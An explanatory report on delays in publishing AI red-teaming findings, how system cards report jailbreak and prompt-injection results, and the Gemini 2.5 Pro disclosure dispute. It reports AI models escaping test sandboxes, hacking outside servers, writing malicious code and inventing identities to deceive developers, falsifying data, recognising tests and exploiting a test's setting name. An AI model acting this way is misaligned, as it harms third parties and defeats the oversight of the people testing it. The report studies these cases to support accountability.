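# Delays in Disclosing AI Red-Teaming Findings and the Accountability Gap They Create

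## What are red-teaming findings, and when is their disclosure late?

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, red-team their own models before and after release, and they pay or invite outsiders to do the same. The findings matter to anyone who uses the model, builds a product on it or has personal data passing through it. The company usually decides how much to publish and when, and until it does, these people may be exposed to risks they don't know about.

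The term "red-teaming" comes from Cold War military exercises in the United States, in which a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. Attacks on a chatbot are often ordinary text. A "jailbreak" is a prompt that gets a model past its developer's restrictions. In a "prompt injection", the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. Attackers can also target the software around the model or try to steal the model.

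Official definitions differ on who counts as a red-teamer. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often with the developer's cooperation. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation. That would exclude most of what companies call red-teaming, since they use the word for internal testing as well.

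AI companies, outside firms and governments all red-team models. OpenAI uses its own staff and GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The card also reports that Gray Swan, an outside firm, tried 1,810 prompt injections on GPT-6 Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that the UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests on Claude Opus 5. But government testers generally need the company's permission to see a model before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release testing.

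### Findings, scores and incidents

A red-teaming finding is a result of this kind of testing, such as a failure rate, a way to defeat a safeguard, or an unexpected behaviour. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually with a score. The two overlap, since red-teamers often report numbers, but they can give different impressions of the same product. Anthropic announced that the safeguards on its Fable 5 model blocked 100% of offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. It then let an automated red-teamer work on the model for up to 400 turns, able to rewind whenever the model blocked it, and 5.4% of the attacks succeeded, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Anthropic added that most of these tasks were simple, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more realistic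 ones. The first figure alone doesn't show how well the safeguards hold up against a determined attacker.

Some findings have no natural score. Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* that the UK institute's red-teamers found a single "universal" jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The important facts about such a finding are the method and whether it still works.

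A system with few red-teaming findings may still have many flaws. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) says that testers aim to cover everything that could go wrong, but *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that they tend to look at risks that are easy to measure, relevant to compliance or already notorious.

A finding is a piece of knowledge, whereas an incident is an event. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in its scheme for what developers should report, placing red-teaming results under risk assessments and concrete harms and "near misses" under a separate heading. A single test can produce both. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their testing environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Law360 covered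 the event in *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. The break-in was an incident that also gave OpenAI a finding about its models.

A misalignment incident is an event in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions, whether or not harm follows. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six such incidents under a new reporting framework, according to The Irish Times' *You do not answer to corporations or governments* (2026).

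### One finding, from discovery to publication

In an invented example, a company has built a model that reads and answers e-mail. Its customer-support staff start using the model on 2 March, about seven weeks before the public can. This is internal deployment, and it already exposes outsiders to risk because customers' messages and records pass through the model.

On 16 March a staff red-teamer hides an instruction in white text at the bottom of an e-mail. The model follows it and sends another customer's order history to a stranger. The attack works in 12 of her 40 attempts, and she and her immediate colleagues know about it.

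Two days later, safety engineers triage the finding. They reproduce it, judge how bad the result could be and how easily an attacker could cause it, and give it a severity rating, in this case "high". Their managers now know as well. The rating determines how fast anyone works on the problem, and outsiders rarely see the reasoning behind it. When a testing partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed-off test environment) and read files outside it, Anthropic rated the episode low severity and published it anyway "for transparency".

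By 30 March, retraining and a filter have cut the success rate to 3 in 40. The product team proposes to accept that rate and monitor for attacks rather than keep working to reduce it, and the head of safety agrees. The only record of this decision is inside the company.

On 7 April a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation with early access under a confidentiality agreement, independently finds the remaining weakness and notifies the company, but the agreement bars it from disclosing the weakness publicly. On 20 April executives read a two-page summary and approve the release, and on 21 April the model goes public. Neither its users nor its downstream deployers, the businesses that build products on it, know about the weakness. On 24 April the company sends a confidential report to a regulator. On 12 May it publishes a system card that gives the failure rate before and after the fix.

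A system card is similar to a model card but longer. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a format for setting out a model's intended uses, test results under various conditions, training data and limits. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, explains that a system card covers the product as deployed, including its safeguards and safety tests. This report calls both kinds of document "safety reports". They can change after publication. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, and on 22 September it corrected health-test results that a misconfigured evaluation had distorted. Readers therefore can't tell from a card's publication date when each result became available or accurate.

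### Four clocks

A disclosure lag is the time between a starting event and disclosure to an audience, and the number means very little unless both the event and the audience are stated. In the invented case, measuring the time to public disclosure from four starting events gives four lags.

| Clock | Starts | Stops | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery to disclosure | 16 March | 12 May | 57 days |
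| Internal deployment to disclosure | 2 March | 12 May | 71 days |
| Public release to safety report | 21 April | 12 May | 21 days |
| Evaluator's notice to disclosure | 7 April | 12 May | 35 days |

The discovery clock measures how long the company knew about the flaw without disclosing it. The internal-deployment clock starts earlier here, when the model first handled outsiders' data, so it includes two weeks when the company didn't yet know about the flaw. It is therefore a better measure of exposure than of blame. OpenAI treats internal use as a source of risk in its own right. Its rules required safeguards for Astra inside the company, and it began with a period of restricted internal use.

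None of these lags is "late" until someone supplies a deadline. Suppose the company had promised a safety report on the day of release, and had agreed that the evaluator could publish 45 days after giving notice. Then the same publication on 12 May is three weeks late by the release clock and ten days early by the notice clock. (Actual pledges and legal deadlines vary in which event they count from.)

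A company's actions also affect the clocks differently. If the company had held the release back to 12 May and published the card that day, the release clock would read zero. That would have helped the public, who would never have used the model uninformed. It would not have helped the support customers, whose records had been at risk since 2 March, and the other three lags would be just as long. The release clock also doesn't measure the delay in disclosing a flaw that somebody discovers in June, after the card is out.

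Outsiders can usually measure only the release clock, because release and publication are both public. The starting dates of the other clocks tend to emerge only when a company or an evaluator gives them. In 2026, the testing vendor Irregular said it had told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. It described all four cases as one issue. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed separately and that Google went last. Without Irregular's date, outsiders could not have compared the four companies on the notice clock.

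### Late, partial, absent and forced disclosure

Late disclosure is the simplest failure, and the easiest to prove once the document exists. Partial disclosure is harder to spot. In the invented case, the company could have published "3 in 40" on time and, without saying anything false, left out the original 12, the decision to accept the remainder, or the evaluator's matching finding. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Audit Cards* that selective reporting can make even a rigorous test misleading. They scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 0 to 2 for how fully each covered various points. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the testers had examined, but 0.35 on the access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 on how they were chosen and paid. These scores are evidence of missing context, but published reports alone can't show whether the companies were hiding findings.

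Disclosure is absent when the company never publishes the finding. Without a published finding, outsiders can't tell whether disclosure is late or absent, or whether the test found nothing. NTIA made a related complaint that model and system cards differ so much in content that readers can't "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

Sometimes a finding becomes public against the company's wishes, through a leak, a court case or an outside researcher who finds the same flaw. In February 2026, for example, New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta made public the results of the company's internal tests of a chatbot product, which Axios reported in *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The state's expert witness, Damon McCoy, cited tests in which Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails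 to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. Meta had not released the product, so a rule that counted delay only from release would not have required the company to disclose the results. That may be reasonable for a prototype that the company shelves because the tests went badly, but it is harder to defend if similar products are already in use.

The audience matters as much as the date. In the invented case, the regulator heard 39 days after discovery and the public 57 days after. A company could also tell the regulator promptly and never tell the public, and some proposals would allow that. Kolt and colleagues propose sending red-teaming results to government, other participating developers and independent experts, and details of training runs to government alone. The general public would receive neither. Confidentiality is reasonable when a finding amounts to working instructions for an attack.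 Coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, handles such findings by first telling those who can fix the flaw, then publishing after a fixed period.

### Accountability, and the gap

Whether a confidential report to a regulator is enough depends on what the regulator can do with it. One useful test is the definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007). The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition also applies to companies with little adjustment.

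Transparency isn't sufficient for accountability under this definition. A company that posts a system card has informed the public, but it has not had to answer anyone's questions about why it accepted 3 failures in 40. Consequences must also be possible, which Bovens thinks separates being held to account from a "non-committal provision of information". He acknowledges that some scholars would drop this condition, and his own version is fairly lenient. The consequences need only be possible, they can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself.

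A court has all of these powers. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms (*New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The penalty was $375 million. The verdict concerned Meta's social media platforms, not the chatbot tests.

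An accountability gap exists when people bear a risk and nobody outside the company can learn of it, judge the company's conduct and impose consequences. This differs from a disclosure lag. In the invented case, the gap opened on 2 March, when customers' records first went through the model. The evaluator's discovery on 7 April did not close it, because the evaluator could neither disclose the flaw nor penalize the company. If the regulator can demand answers and levy fines, the gap closed on 24 April, after 53 days, although the public still did not know about the flaw. If the regulator can only file the report, the gap may have stayed open even after the flaw became public on 12 May, because nobody could make the company answer for it.

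Even a forum with full powers may struggle to say who was at fault, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. For example, a red-teamer might find a flaw, engineers rate it, a product team propose leaving it unfixed, and executives approve a summary. Courts and regulators often avoid this problem by holding the organisation itself responsible, but they can do so only if they learn that something went wrong.

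The phrase "accountability gap" has an older use in AI. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of them at Google, addressed developers' difficulty in spotting the harms of their own systems before launch and in tracing problems to their source afterwards. It proposed an internal audit, in which a dedicated team of employees checks a product against the company's declared principles and documents every stage. The paper argued that outside auditors typically see only a model's outputs, while employees can see how the company built it. It defined accountability as being responsible or answerable for a system and its effects, but didn't require the company to answer to anyone outside it, so a company could complete the audit without disclosing anything. Raji, Smart and colleagues expected the audit's documents to help third parties examine the system,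 but third parties can use them only if the company hands them over.

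## What have companies promised to publish, and what do model cards contain?

AI companies have promised governments that they will publish some of what they learn from red-teaming. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Nine more companies signed over the following year.

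Two of the commitments cover publishing information about red-teaming. Commitment 1 has the companies "publicly disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures". Commitment 6 has them publish a report on each significant new model they release publicly. The report should cover their safety evaluations, the model's main limitations, its effects on society, and "the results of adversarial testing conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". Adversarial testing is another name for red-teaming, so the companies promised to publish their results as well as their methods.

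The companies did not promise a publication date. Commitment 6 calls for a report on each release but doesn't require the two to appear together, so a company that publishes three months after launch has arguably still kept its word. The preamble could support a stricter reading. It describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes making test results public, and this suggests that the results should come out first. But the preamble states principles, and a company could fairly reply that it signed the numbered commitments. The missing deadline came up again in the 2025 dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

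The exceptions are broad. Companies need to disclose evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company decides what is responsible. Some such exception is necessary for findings that would help an attacker.

The commitments also covered only some models. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and its examples of that frontier included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Taken literally, this meant that a company did not have to publish a report on a new model if it was slightly weaker than the best rival model. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). A smaller, cheaper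 model could still fall outside the pledge, even if far more people used it. Because commitment 6 concerns public releases, internal deployment and unreleased products such as Meta's chatbot could also fall outside it.

PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* reported at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In Bovens's terms, the companies offered information but did not agree to answer to a forum.

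In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a second set of pledges at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had gained more signatories by February 2025, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps the full text. In paragraph VII, signatories promise to "provide public transparency" on how they carry out their other commitments, unless this would increase risk or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the ...". They should still share the withheld details with "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate". The White House text has no exception for commercial information.

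The Seoul text is also weaker on red-teaming results. Signatories affirm that they will red-team their models and publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. That wording closely follows the title of White House commitment 6, but it leaves out the safety evaluations and adversarial testing results that the White House text then lists. The Seoul text mentions test results only as something for companies to consider when they assess risk. A company could probably satisfy it by describing its process without publishing any failure rates.

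The one date in the text applies to a different document, the safety framework, which sets out a company's rules for testing for severe risks and responding to the results. Each signatory was to publish its framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. A framework describes what a company plans to do about bad results but doesn't report the results themselves.

### How well companies kept the White House pledges

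Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on their public record up to 31 December 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point only where the company's own published material showed it had met the indicator, so leaks and press reports didn't count. Two scorers separately assessed all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the full team settled the rest. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

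The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to produce evidence.

These totals cover watermarking, public education and other matters as well as red-teaming, so the individual indicators are more useful here. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have commercial reasons to do, and 15 reported inappropriate uses. Two other indicators covered reporting safety evaluations and reporting the adversarial testing behind the decision to deploy. Between 4 and 13 companies must have met each of these, since neither was among the seven indicators that at least 14 companies met or the five that three or fewer met. OpenAI met both, but lost points for how it reported limitations and appropriate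 uses. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area in the White House text.

A zero usually means that the scorers found no public evidence, but a company may have done the work without publishing anything. This is a serious weakness in the study for most commitments, but much less so for commitment 6, which is a promise to publish. The scores are less informative about quality, because a thin report earns the same point as a thorough one. They also don't measure delay, since a report that existed by the end of 2024 could count whether it appeared on launch day or long afterwards.

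In an earlier check with similar results, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found evidence that companies had adopted red-teaming, but less evidence of progress on public reporting.

### From model cards to system cards

Most public reporting takes the form of a model card or system card. On Hugging Face, each model's page can display its card, a text file with a short machine-readable header. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the standard template has sections on bias, risks and limitations, but that these are optional and developers often write little in them.

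Of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026, 498 (99.6%) had a model card and 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields. About a quarter had a card without any such fields.

The 75.2% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the developers reported safety tests. Chae and colleagues also searched the cards for words from a US government list of AI risks. They found terms about information security in 288 cards, about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in 256, and about bias in 183. A keyword search can't distinguish a failure rate from a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", and they complain that many cards contain only such warnings. Those cards are of little use to downstream deployers because they don't describe the testing method, the failures observed, or the kinds of attack that broke the model's safety behaviour.

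In the same study, popular models did not have better cards, even though more people ask questions about them. Download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much the cards covered, while who developed the model mattered a good deal. Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain more safety terms, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain fewer.

All of these are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The model card may be the only safety information that comes with the download, and the developer can do little to monitor how the model is used afterwards. Companies that keep their most capable models on their own servers publish much longer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose writer says they skipped parts of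 the card. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic issued a list of corrections, including fixes to charts that had named the wrong model.

System cards are also no longer self-contained, so readers may have to assemble one model's red-teaming record from several documents. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August 2026, which Anthropic published in redacted form. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

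### The red-teaming pages of the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, so the lag measured from release was zero. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety framework, meaning it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That was a good reason to red-team it hard, and the card describes at length how OpenAI and outside testers did so.

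| Tester | Version tested | Time or effort stated | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own red-teamers | Model with its safeguards | About 200,000 GPU-hours for part of the work | New jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits |
| Four unnamed private firms | Model with its safeguards | None | No jailbreak that met the severity criteria |
| Gray Swan | Checkpoint with safeguards on | 15 attempts per scenario | 8.5% estimated attack success |
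| Apollo Research | "Near-final" checkpoint | Three days | False data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | None | Out-of-bounds attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| SecureBio | Safeguarded configuration | None | Refused 82.9% of requests it should have refused |

A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its development. Apollo, a safety research organisation, tested one that OpenAI calls "representative" of the final model. This is plausible, but readers can't verify it because they can't compare the checkpoint with the model they are using. The card doesn't identify a checkpoint for the four private firms or the UK institute.

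Apollo's entry shows why the length of a test matters. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI published that caveat, and without it readers would probably find the 0.17% more reassuring than they should.

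The UK institute put Astra in simulated cyber tests where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out its use more explicitly. For example, it wrote malicious code for an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the developers. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute was still investigating whether this explained the attacks. The finding was thus published while still preliminary, which is a point in favour of publishing early.

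The results from the four private firms are harder to interpret. OpenAI showed them more than ordinary users see, including which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. An attack first had to get the model to do things that OpenAI's policies prohibit. OpenAI then measured how much of its ability the model had lost, because jailbroken models often perform worse. The card doesn't give the cut-off or the number of attacks that fell short of it, so the firms may have found nothing or several lesser weaknesses. The card also leaves out how long the firms worked, their own accounts of the work, and their names, so readers can't ask them about it.

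OpenAI's own red-teamers found new jailbreaks using the model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies, which outside attackers would not have access to. OpenAI reports that it put mitigations in place and was still testing them. It doesn't say how many jailbreaks the red-teamers found, when they found them, how serious the jailbreaks were, or how often they worked after the mitigations.

The figures for testing effort are hard to compare. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The 200,000 hours for Astra cover only one measured portion of the work and exclude the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI also says its newer attackers are more efficient. It may well have tested Astra harder than GPT-5.6, but the published figures don't show whether it did.

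The card also reports two prompt-injection results that were measured differently. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of the injections hidden in third-party content, counted per query. Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁵, or about 3.1%, so the counting method explains part of the difference. Gray Swan's attacks also came from a curated set, which may explain much of the rest. The repeated-attempt figure is more relevant to a deployer whose product reads thousands of strangers' e-mails.

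OpenAI says the card's account of its safeguards against severe risks is a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The company's safety advisers and leaders relied on the internal report when they approved the release. The White House commitments allow companies to leave out such details, but readers can't check whether the summary fairly represents the full report, or whether everything omitted would be dangerous to publish.

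### Results with and without safeguards

Developers can test a model alone or with the filters, monitors and account restrictions added in a product. They often call the results pre-mitigation and post-mitigation, respectively. The distinction isn't sharp, because training a model to refuse is itself a safeguard. Developers can measure what a model could do without that training by testing a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses.

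Without the pre-mitigation result, readers may mistake a refusal for an inability. One test in the Astra card has 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical knowledge needed to create a biological threat. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. But it declined to answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. The model's real ability presumably lies between the two scores, and OpenAI took the cautious view that it had passed the threshold.

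Post-mitigation results are necessary because they describe what users encounter. OpenAI's main jailbreak tests left out the classifiers that guard the public product, and the company says the product is much harder to jailbreak. Someone who read only those test results would overestimate the danger to the public.

OpenAI measured how often models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in simulated office work, both with and without a written policy telling the model when to ask for the user's approval. With both figures, a reader can work out how much of the safety comes from the model and how much from the policy.

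| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The right-hand column applies to most users because the policy is the default. But a business deploying the models might replace OpenAI's instructions with its own. On these figures, dropping the policy would more than double Sol's rate and barely change Astra's. The business couldn't have known this if OpenAI had published only the right-hand column.

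A single test result "with safeguards" would also conceal differences between users and between product interfaces. Ordinary users of Astra got a working demonstration of an exploit in 2.4% of the relevant test tasks, while vetted security professionals using a less restricted service called Daybreak Blue got one in 92%. OpenAI intends this difference, because defenders need such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour also doesn't cover Astra in the Chat Completions API, one of the routes by which other companies build on the model. OpenAI says this is because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

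### Tests that nobody reports

Partial disclosure can also mean leaving out whole tests that went badly. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named a similar problem in research the "file drawer problem" in 1979. Researchers tend to publish studies that find an effect and leave the others in a drawer, so the published studies exaggerate the effect. An AI company is tempted to do the opposite and withhold the studies in which red-teamers found something, because those are the most embarrassing.

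Selective reporting can mislead readers even when each test is run honestly. Suppose a model fails on 10% of harmful prompts, and a company tests it with 20 prompts at a time. The chance that a given batch produces no failures is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the company runs ten batches, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 73%. The company could then truthfully publish a test in which the model refused every harmful prompt. A team that keeps adjusting a test until it "works" may select results this way without noticing. Readers can't properly judge the published result unless they know that the company ran ten batches.

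A company can also test several checkpoints and report the best, or leave findings below a severity threshold out of its count. Companies don't have to omit such findings, and Anthropic didn't omit the low-severity Mythos 5.1 sandbox episode.

Companies also change which tests they report in model cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score near the maximum on them. This is reasonable because such tests no longer distinguish one model from another, but without a final score, readers can't rule out that the new model did worse. OpenAI handled two retiring biology tests better by publishing their results one last time along with their flaws. In one, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some earlier checkpoints worked out that there was only one, because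 the name of a setting in the test environment included "single_true". On 9 September OpenAI also removed a chart from the card's section on how models reason about their own tests, saying that it had caused confusion. The change log records the removal, so readers at least know that a chart is missing.

The card includes unflattering results. Astra triggered more warnings than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and it refused harmless biology questions slightly more often. The UK institute's findings were also unflattering. These results are some evidence that OpenAI didn't publish only good news, but they can't establish that the card is complete.

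Readers can't judge whether the Astra card is complete without a list of every test the company ran, including those it abandoned, and the card has no such list. The White House commitments arguably call for one, because they cover reporting on "the safety evaluations conducted", not only the evaluations a company prefers to disclose.

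## How long after release have safety reports appeared?

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on the day it released the model. In early 2025, companies sometimes took much longer. Google took 22 days to publish a first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model on the market. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

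The table below uses the release clock, starting from the first day the public could use each model.

| Model | First public access | First safety report | Lag in days | Red-teaming or outside tests in it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days after release | 22 | Unconfirmed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | No detailed results |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned at launch | No report | None |
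| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | 0 or 1 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August 2025 | About 20 to 50 | Unconfirmed |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | By 13 October 2026 | 0 | Yes, in a separate October report |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
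| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

This sample is hand-picked and leans towards launches that drew complaints in 2025 and flagship launches in autumn 2026, so an average of the lags would mean very little. It has no rows for Claude Fable 5.2, Mistral Large 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo, but that is not evidence that they lack safety reports.

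TIME, the source of the 22-day figure for Deep Research, also reported in late August 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had yet to release any safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. But xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the day it was last updated. xAI may have posted the card after that date, or TIME may have missed it. If xAI first published the card on 20 August, the lag was between 20 and 50 days, depending on when in July the model was released. If there was still no card on 29 August, the lag was at least 29 days.

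Google's dates have a similar problem. *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of its cards, gives 27 June 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the first card came out in April. The index shows when each card was last updated, so a card may have first appeared earlier than its listed date. Argon's card is dated the day of general release, so it can't have been late for that release. The index doesn't show whether the cards for Carbon and Neon were late. A November version lists neither model, but its newest entry is from 5 November, so it may predate both public releases. Google opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), and Neon on 18 November, the date of *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026).

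A report can also appear soon after release and still be of little use. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what seven companies had each published about a leading model. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 Opus and a sister model ran to 122 pages. Meta's card for Llama 4 Maverick ran to about 14 pages and mentioned tests for biological and cyber risks but gave no numbers. DeepSeek had published a 22-page technical report on its R1 model that did not cover safety evaluations.

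### Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to August 2025

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, a model anyone could use for free. Google advertised that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about its safety tests. The release is the first entry in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development.

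On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report. They had also asked whether the UK or US government institutes had tested the model, and Google hadn't answered. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

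Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Fortune counted six pages and TIME eight. The card had only a brief section on safety tests and didn't mention outside testing. In it, Google promised a report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon", and a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and complained that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to trick the model into giving bioweapon instructions. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) also quotes Google's reply that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

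On 28 April Google updated the card to 17 pages. According to TIME, the new version detailed specific evaluations and reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. It also mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. The technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June.

The lag in the table is therefore the shortest of several possible figures. The first safety document appeared 22 days after release, information on how much the model could help a hacker appeared after 34 days, and the full technical report appeared after 84.

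The dispute resumed on 29 August, when PauseAI's UK branch published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it and to publish safety reports on a set timeline. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and other outsiders involved in testing each release and say exactly when they tested.

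Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, check its models for safety and had done so for Gemini 2.5. But Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after the release on 25 March, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it. Google named three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. TIME's article doesn't specify when they had access, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested the model before its release.

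### Did Google break a promise?

The White House and Seoul commitments set no date for safety reports, so Google kept its word on a literal reading. A critic can answer that people decide whether to use a model when it comes out, so a promise to inform them does little good if the information arrives a month later. Google could also have said when it signed that it wanted a month. Expecting reports at release fits the purpose of the pledges better, but the text doesn't require it, so Google's denial was at least arguable.

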